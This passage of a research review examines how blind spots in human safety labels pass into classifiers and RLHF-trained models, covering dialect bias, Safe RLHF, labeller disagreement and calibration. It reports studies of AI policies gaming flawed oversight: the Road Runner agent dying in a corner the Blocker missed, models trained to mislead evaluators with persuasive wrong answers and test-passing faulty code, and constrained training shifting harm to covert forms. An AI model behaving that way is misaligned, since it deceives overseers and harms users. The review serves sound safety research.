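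Other methods try to find and discard wrong labels, assuming that a model has more trouble fitting them than correct ones. This assumption is reasonable for random errors, but a blind spot produces wrong labels that agree with one another and are easy to fit, so the rare correct label looks like the mistake.

Islam and colleagues tested two such methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix. They blurred or otherwise degraded images and had a pool of classifiers label them. For example, lowering the contrast in a photograph of a dog hides the fur and snout until the silhouette looks like a black cat. On some of these datasets, the two methods failed in ways they did not when unreliable classifiers had mislabelled a similar share of the images. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm they will do.

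### When the test set has the same errors

Errors in test labels can make a classifier look worse or better than it is. In the blood-cell study, the classifier trained on five judgements per image was right about 81.1% of the cells but matched only 73.1% of the held-out labels, because those labels contained random errors. A blind spot in the labels raises the classifier's score instead, as in the majority-vote example, because the test counts it as correct when it misses the same dangers the labellers missed.

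As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 vision models on 10,980 test images. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the recorded errors were on images that later checks had flagged as mislabelled. A developer who tuned a model to remove those errors would be teaching it the labellers' mistakes.

A high score on a safety test may not reflect an ability to recognize danger. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited six tests of whether models notice danger in a photograph. A typical item pairs a question about the best camera settings for moving trains with a photograph taken either from above a rail yard or from the track itself. In one test, the unsafe photographs tended to be larger files, and a rule that labeled an image "unsafe" if its longer side exceeded 640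 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. The rule matched or beat six of the seven commercial models tested. On a corrected set of images, it did no better than chance.

Training data can contain similar shortcuts even when every label is correct. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for prompts in many languages. Its developers at first translated only the harmful training examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers fixed this by translating harmless examples as well, which they could do because they had noticed the pattern.

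### Dialect and offensiveness

The best-known demonstration that labellers' bias passes into classifiers concerns false alarms. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English, a dialect where some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary. Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, although speakers of the dialect understand the first as harmless.

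Sap and colleagues found that, in a dataset of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. They then trained a classifier on the dataset. Among tweets that labellers had not marked offensive, the classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

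The classifier was still more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%) when measured against the dataset's own labels. Both results can hold because labellers had marked at least 87% of the African American English tweets in the test data "offensive", leaving few on which the classifier could raise a false alarm. A developer who checked only accuracy for each dialect would have concluded that the classifier worked especially well for speakers of African American English, the group it treated worst.

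The researchers also ran the classifier on tweets from outside the dataset. It classified 38.7% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 18.5% of those in white-aligned English. This comparison doesn't check the classifier against the biased labels, but it does assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other, as Sap and colleagues state.

The researchers then tested whether context would change the labels. Without information about dialect, labellers said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone. A separate group, told the likely dialect and asked to consider what it implied about the author's race, said this of 33.1%. Part of the bias therefore came from missing context, and a developer could remove that part before training by giving labellers the context.

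*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same pattern in five sets of tweets. Classifiers trained on each set showed a bias against African American English. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in the dialect as racist, while a labeller's own race made no difference to those ratings. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the same labellers were also less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A single error rate per class can't describe this pattern, because the same beliefs produced false alarms on one kind of text and misses on another.

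Newer models still have this problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which developers train on people's preferences and use to score a chatbot's replies during training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language (the paper's term) and often scored such texts lower than equivalents in mainstream English. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model rated African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

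### Relabelling difficult prompts

Replacing the labels and retraining the classifier measures the labels' effect more directly. *Paved with True Intents* did this with 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix to which three classifiers together had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. In October 2025, six university students labelled the prompts without seeing the original labels, most of which came from GPT-4 or other automated methods. The students typically spent about a minute on each prompt.

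The labels changed for 27.5% of the prompts. Among adversarial prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's safeguards, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts. *Paved with True Intents* suggests that disguises fool automated labellers more than they fool people. If the students were right, the noise in the original labels was example-dependent, and those labels missed harm more often in adversarial prompts.

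The researchers then trained two classifiers on the same prompts by the same procedure, changing only the labels. They compared the results by F1, which combines precision (*P*, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) with recall (*R*):

*F*1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when either precision or recall is low. In the majority-vote example, precision against the truth is 1 and recall is 0.671, so F1 is 0.80, but F1 against the labels is 1. For the WildGuardMix prompts, the students' labels raised mean F1 on held-out tests from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the students' one-sentence descriptions of what each user wanted raised it to 0.822.

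A gain of 0.011 is small for a change to more than a quarter of the labels. The moderate agreement between the students may partly explain this, and the training method may also have strengthened the effect of wrong labels. A large model wrote a justification for each label it was given, and a smaller model learned from both, so the smaller model was also trained on arguments for the wrong labels.

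### Correcting each labeller's bias

Relabelling replaces one group's judgement with another's. Epping and colleagues instead kept the original labellers and estimated how each one tended to err. Workers gave the probability, from 0% to 100%, that a cell was a blast. Some of the images belonged to a calibration set whose true classes the researchers knew. By comparing a worker's answers on those images with the truth, they fitted a curve that turned that worker's stated probability *p* into a corrected one, *r*:

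ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) = *α* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*.

The slope *α* corrects overconfidence. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0, an answer of 80% becomes 67%. The shift *β* corrects a lean towards one answer. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = −1, an answer of 50% becomes 27%. The researchers averaged the corrected answers for each remaining image and labelled it a blast if the average exceeded 50%.

The first experiment used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a general marketplace for small online tasks. Its calibration set had 60 images, and each worker judged 20 of them. The second experiment used an app for labelling medical images, and many of its participants were medical students. Its calibration set had 249 images. The table shows the results when the researchers pooled all the judgements for each image, more than 50 on average.

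| | First experiment: before | After | Second experiment: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels correct | 81.6% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| Labels for blast cells correct | 80.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Labels for other cells correct | 83.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 94.0% |
| Trained classifier correct on new images | 86.0% | 86.9% | 89.2% | 96.0% |

In the first experiment, the correction sharply reduced missed blasts but increased false alarms, and the classifier gained less than a percentage point. The second experiment had a stronger shared bias to remove. Its participants leaned towards "blast", perhaps because people with medical training consider a missed cancer worse than a false alarm.

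Extra votes had done little to reduce that lean. In the second experiment, a separate group gave plain yes-or-no answers. Raising the number of votes per image from five to about 62 cut the majority's errors on blast cells from 10.4% to 1.7%, but its errors on other cells fell only from 32% to 22%. A classifier trained on the larger set of votes matched 99.3% of its training labels but only 88.4% of the same images' true classes.

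The correction hardly changed the accuracy of individual workers. It improved the pooled labels mainly by moving overconfident answers towards 50%, where they counted for less in the average. In the first experiment, just six judgements per worker on known images achieved most of the gain.

But the method cannot start without those known images, because no one can tell from the answers alone whether a worker who says "blast" 70% of the time is biased or has received many blasts. An image counted as "known" if three specialists had classified it independently and agreed, and the researchers used no images on which the specialists disagreed. If all three had made the same mistake, the correction would have shifted the workers' answers towards it.

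Safety teams could build a similar calibration set from replies that specialists had checked, but like probe trials, it would help only with dangers that somebody already recognised. The method uses a single curve for each labeller, so any two replies that the labeller rated alike get the same corrected value. If a labeller gives a covertly dangerous reply and a harmless one a 5% chance of being unsafe, they stay tied after correction. It is also unclear whether the method can correct misses that happen because a danger is rare, since Epping and colleagues showed blasts and other cells about equally often and left that question open.

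## What happens when a policy is trained to satisfy flawed labels?

A safety classifier judges the replies it receives. Training can change the output of a policy, the model that chooses what to write or do, until the classifier approves that output. If the classifier wrongly passes one kind of dangerous reply, and that kind earns a high reward, training makes the policy produce it more often.

In some of these mistakes, the classifier passes a reply that a labeller would mark unsafe. Developers can correct these by having people label the policy's new replies. But if the labellers have a blind spot, they will repeat the mistake in the new labels.

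### Reward with a limit on cost

In constrained training, developers use two learned scores, a reward *R* for doing the task well and a cost *C* for danger. The aim is to

maximise E[*R*] while keeping E[*C*] ≤ *b*,

where E means the average over the policy's replies and *b* is the limit. A common algorithm turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

E[*R*] − *λ*(E[*C*] − *b*).

The penalty weight *λ* rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

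*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the standard version for language models. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a model generates replies, and training favours those that score well on a second model that predicts people's judgements. Labellers marked each reply safe or unsafe under the 14 harm categories used for BeaverTails. They also ranked pairs of replies, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained the reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained the cost model. As in the BeaverTails work, a positive cost means unsafe.

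Ranking helpfulness and safety separately made the work less confusing for labellers. A detailed answer to "How to become a serial killer" can be both more helpful and more harmful than another reply. Labellers agreed 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

Ideally, every reply would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found that hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. This lets low-cost replies offset high-cost ones. For example, one reply with a cost of 4 and four with a cost of −1 average zero. The researchers could make the limit stricter by requiring an average below zero.

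"Safe RLHF" trained the chatbot Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting labels on the current model's replies in each round and adding red-team prompts from the second round on. The share of replies that labellers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. But labellers also made this final measurement, so the 2.45% would not include any harm in their blind spots.

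### A choice between three replies

Suppose a user asks how to lose ten kilograms before a wedding, and the chatbot can reply in three ways. The safe reply suggests a gradual diet. The openly unsafe one recommends starvation and illegal stimulants. The covertly unsafe one recommends a supplement at a dose that damages the liver, which the labellers don't know. Say the rewards are 1, 3 and 2, and the learned costs are 0, 1 and 0. With a penalty weight of 5 and a cost limit of zero, the scores are

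- safe: 1 − 5 × 0 = 1
- openly unsafe: 3 − 5 × 1 = −2
- covertly unsafe: 2 − 5 × 0 = 2

The policy learns to recommend the supplement. If the cost model had correctly given that reply a cost of 1, the reply would have scored −3 and the safe reply would have scored higher.

No penalty weight, however large, makes the safe reply score highest, because the covertly unsafe reply scores 2 at every weight. The openly unsafe reply scores highest when the weight is below 1, and the covertly unsafe reply does when it is above 1.

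Real training is usually less absolute. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the chatbot goes on giving all three replies some of the time. In a standard version of this penalty, at a strength of 1, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by *e* to the power of its score, then rescales the results to total 100%. If the original model gave the three replies 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the outcome would be:

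| Reply | Before training | Trained on reward alone | Penalty weight 5 | Penalty weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70% | 28.6% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Openly unsafe | 20% | 60.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Covertly unsafe | 10% | 11.1% | 27.7% | 28.0% |

With a penalty weight of 5, the harm labellers can see falls from 20% of replies to 1%, while total harm falls only from 30% to 28.7%. Most of the harm has moved to the kind labellers miss. The constraint is still worth having, since training on reward alone would have made 71.4% of replies unsafe.

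The shift depends on the covertly unsafe reply getting a higher reward than the safe one. If both had a reward of 1, the covert reply's share would rise only from 10% to 12.3%. If its reward were 0, its share would fall to 4.9%. So training increases only the hidden harms that help a reply score well. Advice that sounds confident and promises quick results is a plausible example.

Recent theoretical work strengthens guarantees about the constraint without changing what it measures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will satisfy its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms converge on the best policy without fitting a separate reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order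 Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to satisfy the constraints, including those run only to collect feedback. These guarantees cover harmlessness as measured by human feedback, so a chatbot that always recommended the supplement would have zero measured harm and satisfy the constraint.

### An agent that got past its classifier

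In an early experiment with video games, a policy found a classifier's mistakes. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted agents to learn by trial and error without ever making certain errors. They chose three Atari games and defined one catastrophe in each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

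For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold to avoid misses, even if that meant false alarms. The Blocker replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

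Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, the agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing any. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

That was the second attempt at Road Runner. In this game an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed there because the corner looked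 different from the rest of the screen. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

The agent didn't need to understand the Blocker to find gaps in it, because the agent tried actions partly at random and training reinforced those that got past it and earned points. Developers can also search for such gaps on purpose and train the classifier on what they find.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames that had trained the Blocker. Retraining it on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. This shows how much a small number of wrong labels can matter once a policy is optimising against them. But the researchers had done the original labelling themselves and could recognise their mistakes when they looked again. They would not have recognised mistakes caused by a blind spot.

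The catastrophes were also unusually easy to label. The researchers chose only ones that a person could avert at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. A lost point in Pong would have been much harder to label, since the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. Many dangers in real use also appear long after the error that causes them, like the deleted backups that do no harm until a disk fails.

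The researchers also penalised some agents heavily for catastrophes without blocking them. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but never stopped causing them. Further tests in Pong pointed to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learnt as it trains on other experience. An agent that had avoided the forbidden zone for a long time would lose the habit and have to relearn it. This is a good reason to leave a filter in place after training, even if the policy already seems safe.

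Further labelling also becomes slower once the agent learns to avoid catastrophes, because it produces fewer examples of them. In Pong, the Blocker needed 120 examples. The agent attempted a catastrophe about every 166 frames, and a person took 0.8 seconds per frame, so collecting them took about four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid the zone, it would have attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 would have taken around 110 days. The labeller would also have been more likely to miss them, because people miss the most when the event they are watching for is very rare.

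### Convincing people without being right

The Road Runner agent got past a classifier. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training can also produce wrong answers that people accept as correct. They used programming problems and questions about long stories because both have known right answers, which are harder to find for safety.

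For the story questions, the researchers trained a model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar answers, and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten.

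| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct. On the story questions, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. On the programming problems, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people were likely to try. One of its programs passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The more faulty program therefore looked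 better to the evaluator, as the covertly unsafe reply does in the diet example.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to a check by GPT-4o. The reward model didn't receive the story. Neither the policy nor the reward model could do much to favour the right answer, so training could reward little except persuasive argument.

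When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again withheld the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as it had in the original set-up. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They found less fault with the programming result, although the experiment's code had also truncated about a third of those problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

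Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because people who check long documents in a hurry also miss things. The paper didn't explain this, and the critics are right that it presented the set-up as ordinary practice. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to what happens when the reward model can check an answer, but they are more relevant to blind spots, where it can't. A labeller who doesn't know the correct dose of a medicine is in the same position as a reward model without the story, because both can judge only how good the argument sounds.

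Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' own control experiment supports the view that the reward matters, since models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Open and hidden prejudice

Human feedback can also remove the harm that people recognise and leave a related harm unchanged. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) measured overt racial prejudice in language models by asking them about Black people directly. They measured covert prejudice by giving the models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asking what the writer was like, without mentioning race. Many of the tweets came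 in pairs with the same meaning, so a different answer within a pair had to be a reaction to the dialect.

One study compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. When the question mentioned race, the score for the words the models most associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). GPT-3's list included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "imaginative". When only the dialect differed, the score went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant change. GPT-3.5 still associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "dirty".

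Hofmann and colleagues argue that people generally know about overt racism, so developers filter it out of training data and labellers mark it down. Far fewer people recognise covert racism, and developers had no measures against it, but it can still affect models' decisions. In hypothetical murder trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models they tested chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

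GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by training their own models. They applied three methods of preference training to Llama 3 8B and repeated one on Mistral 7B. They also tried different sets of labels, including those from Safe RLHF. Overt associations changed more easily than covert ones, which changed little in any version. Llama 3 associated both very bad and very good traits with African American English, so its covert bias was less uniformly negative than the bias Hofmann and colleagues had found. Adding training text in the dialect shifted the associations somewhat but did not remove the overall pattern.

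Covert bias also persists in a wider range of models. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with publicly available weights on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, did better than the American standard in tenant screening but worse as the relationship became more personal. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so the results for those varieties may partly reflect how the model imitates Nigerian writing.

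The covert prejudice did not clearly grow, so these results don't show harm moving from an overt form to a covert one. Prejudice against a dialect probably does little to raise a chatbot's reward, so training has no strong tendency to increase it. But a developer who tested only for overt racism would have seen a large improvement and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

### Who can see the danger?

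Whether more labels help depends on who has the missing information, the person or the agent. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied cases where the person has it. Their example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator that has no ambulances. On a real road, the car can't tell an ambulance from other traffic, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. They call this a blind spot, but it is the agent's, and a person watching can see the problem at once.

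Even so, no number of "safe" labels can prove that the car's usual action in a situation is always right, because the car treats a road with an ambulance and a road without one as the same situation. A single "unacceptable" label is enough to prove that the action is sometimes wrong there. If one encounter in 1,000 involves an ambulance, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 randomly chosen encounters include none. It would take about 3,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

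Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a model to predict where an agent might have a blind spot, so that the agent could ask a person for help there. Asking works in this case because the person knows the answer. The method assumes that features the agent can't perceive are related to ones it can. For example, an agent that can't identify ambulances may still perceive their size and colour, which tend to differ from those of cars. The method beat simpler alternatives in two games with simulated human feedback.

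An agent can also have information that its supervisor lacks. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a partly collapsed bracket, but the operator can't see the damage from the floor. If the shelf is sound, grabbing the item quickly is worth 430 points on average. If the bracket is broken, it is worth −840, because the load will probably fall into the aisle. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the expected value is

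0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49.

This is positive, so the operator would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking loses 100 points and would change nothing, so the robot takes the item without asking, with an expected result of −840. The operator would step in only if the chance of a hazard seemed higher than about 34%.

The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The operator then infers from the question that the shelf is dangerous and stops the robot, for a loss of 100 instead of an expected loss of 840. The robot isn't sure that this operator would object to the risk, but in Tong's model asking is worthwhile as long as the chance of an objection is above about 12%.

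The operator can also learn from accidents. In the example, nine out of ten attempts with a broken bracket end in a visible fall or spill, so the operator would soon become suspicious. Tong shows that learning takes longer when dangerous and harmless actions have similar visible results.

Tong's robot and operator share a goal, so the robot can ask honestly. A policy trained only on danger labels may have no incentive to do so. If labellers see the same video whether the bracket is sound or broken, they will mark both attempts "safe", and every pause to ask will look like a delay. Developers would have to reward warnings directly and have someone inspect the shelf often enough to discourage false ones. They could also train a model to calculate the danger from the sensor data before anything visibly fails.

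## What can disagreement between labellers reveal?

Sometimes one labeller misses a danger that another sees, and this appears in the data only as a difference between their labels. Disagreement can therefore be an early sign that some labellers have a blind spot. Disagreement can also come from carelessness, unclear instructions or different values, and researchers are divided over whether to remove it or study it.

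### Disagreement as error

On the older view, every example has one true label, and labellers disagree because some of them get it wrong. A majority vote corrects this crudely, since it gives a careless labeller the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a better method for medical records, which often contain errors. It estimates how often each person errs, even when nobody knows the right answers. For danger labels, it has four steps:

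1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and calculate how often each labeller marks unsafe examples "unsafe" and how often they mark harmless ones "unsafe". Also calculate what share of all examples is unsafe.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each example is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

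Suppose step 2 finds that half the examples are unsafe. Labeller A marks 95% of unsafe examples "unsafe" and 5% of harmless ones. Labellers B and C are much less reliable, with rates of 60% and 40%. If A marks a reply "unsafe" while B and C mark it "safe", step 3 compares two products:

- if the reply is unsafe: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076
- if the reply is harmless: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009

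The probability that the reply is unsafe is 0.076/(0.076 + 0.009), or 89%, so the one reliable labeller outweighs the other two.

This method is still widely used, but it depends on two assumptions that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. Labellers must err independently of one another given the true label, and their errors must be class-dependent. Blind spots violate both assumptions because labellers tend to miss the same kind of example.

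### Disagreement as information

The newer view is that labellers often disagree because they differ in what they know, have lived through or care about. *PluriHarms* (2026) warns that averaging these differences away could produce systems that reflect only a narrow set of values.

Labellers can disagree about what a text means or about whether to object to it. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes two kinds of meaning that a reader has to infer. One follows from cues in the text, such as a late sign that the writer is being sarcastic, and the other depends on ideas that readers bring with them. A labeller who missed the sarcasm will probably change the label once somebody points it out, but one who understood the post and doesn't mind it has overlooked nothing and has no reason to change the label.

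With few labellers, it is hard to tell real disagreement from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean a real difference of opinion or that one person misread the post.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels than usual. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States labelled the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers excluded 19 people for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 verdicts on each conversation. Labellers answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe".

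In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36% of the 25 White labellers and 70% of the 23 Black labellers marked this unsafe. If a developer picked three of the White labellers at random, a majority of the three would say "unsafe" about 29% of the time, compared with about 79% for three of the Black labellers.

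That example is unusually stark. *GRASP* (2023) compared agreement within a group to the group's agreement with everyone else. In DICES, the ratio was 1.14 for Latine labellers and 1.26 for White men. A ratio of 1 would mean that belonging to the group made no difference. Homan and colleagues also found that race, gender and age mattered in combination, so averages for a single characteristic can hide differences. But some of their groups were small, such as the ten Indigenous labellers.

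The experts who write the labelling guidelines also judged the 350 conversations. In 30% of them, the experts said "unsafe" while the majority of labellers said "safe". The reverse happened in only 4%. The majority may have missed dangers that the experts recognised, or the experts may have been applying company rules that most people don't share. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and poor task design.

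### Choosing whose labels count

A website has to allow or remove each comment, even when its users disagree about it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that predicts how each labeller would judge a new comment and lets the website choose whose predicted judgements count.

The classifier learnt from 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280 labellers. Like a film recommendation service, it predicts each person's rating, using the comment's text and what it has learnt about that labeller and the groups they belong to. A moderator specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury, perhaps with six women and four Black members. The system draws 100 such juries from the labellers, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and uses the median of those averages.

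Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives each comment a single score. For Black labellers, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Some improvement was inevitable, since a single score can't match five people who disagree. A version given labellers' groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling individuals. This fits earlier research reviewed in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), which found that people's moral values and individual labelling habits predict their safety labels better than demographics do. Demographic information is easier to collect, however, and can serve as a rough substitute.

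When 16 content moderators designed their own juries, an average of 13.6% of decisions changed between "toxic" and "not toxic". The changes tended to involve comments that the original labellers had disagreed about more. The share of non-White members on the moderators' juries was 2.9 times the share among the original labellers.

Jury learning makes the choice of labellers explicit, but it can't show that the choice is right. Gordon and colleagues point out that choosing racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. Taking the median jury gives little protection against errors that most or all jurors make. And since the system predicts jurors' verdicts from their past labels, it has no basis for predicting that a juror would object to a danger the real person has always overlooked.

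### Inferring each labeller's rules

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. A developer can explain the task again to a labeller who misunderstood it, or reword an ambiguous rule, but if labellers hold different values, the developer has to decide whose to follow. Asking labellers for their reasons is expensive, and people often explain their own decisions inaccurately. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each labeller's working rules from the labels alone, using what they call Annotator Policy Models.

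The researchers first had GPT-4o list the words and phrases in BeaverTails that were relevant to safety, and condensed these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software then marked which concepts were present in each example, usually about ten. The researchers fitted a separate simple model to predict each labeller's labels from the concepts. One version adds up weights, and the other learns rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are both present". Both treat an example as safe unless some concept counts against it.

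The researchers first tested the method on five AI models used as labellers, which disagreed on 10–20% of the BeaverTails examples. On the BeaverTails examples about drugs and weapons, the fitted models predicted 71–83% of the AI labellers' verdicts and about 90% of the dataset's own labels. On WildGuardMix, they predicted 74–80% of the AI labellers' verdicts, so the abstract's figure of over 80% describes only the better results. The rule-based version did worse on the examples that matter most for safety, recognising 47–78% of those that an AI labeller had marked unsafe. The rules therefore leave out much of what these labellers objected to.

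The method recovered a difference that the researchers had planted. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules unique to the first copy were about drugs, and those unique to the second were about weapons.

For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's inferred rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some people had misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's last reply. They marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, even when the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts accepted such replies, but the labelling policy didn't clearly cover them.

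The researchers also compared demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to mark this unsafe, while older labellers were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated labellers marked the reply unsafe, while those with a high school education or less marked it safe. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority had marked safe. The researchers suggest adding those rules to the majority's to keep the minority's objections.

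The models show what labellers disagree about but, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, not why. The college-educated labellers may have known of a risk in the advice about the cough, which would suggest a blind spot in the other group. Or they may have disliked chatbots giving medical advice at all, which would suggest a difference in values. The concepts also mostly describe what a text contains. If labellers consider a reply dangerous because it leaves out a warning, the method can detect that objection only if somebody has added a concept for the omission.

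### Labellers with direct experience

People who know a subject well often notice dangers that others miss, but they can disagree with one another. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied harm to disabled people from chatbot replies. They wrote 175 prompts and collected a reply to each from three models, 525 replies in all. Two of four labellers with experience of disability labelled each reply.

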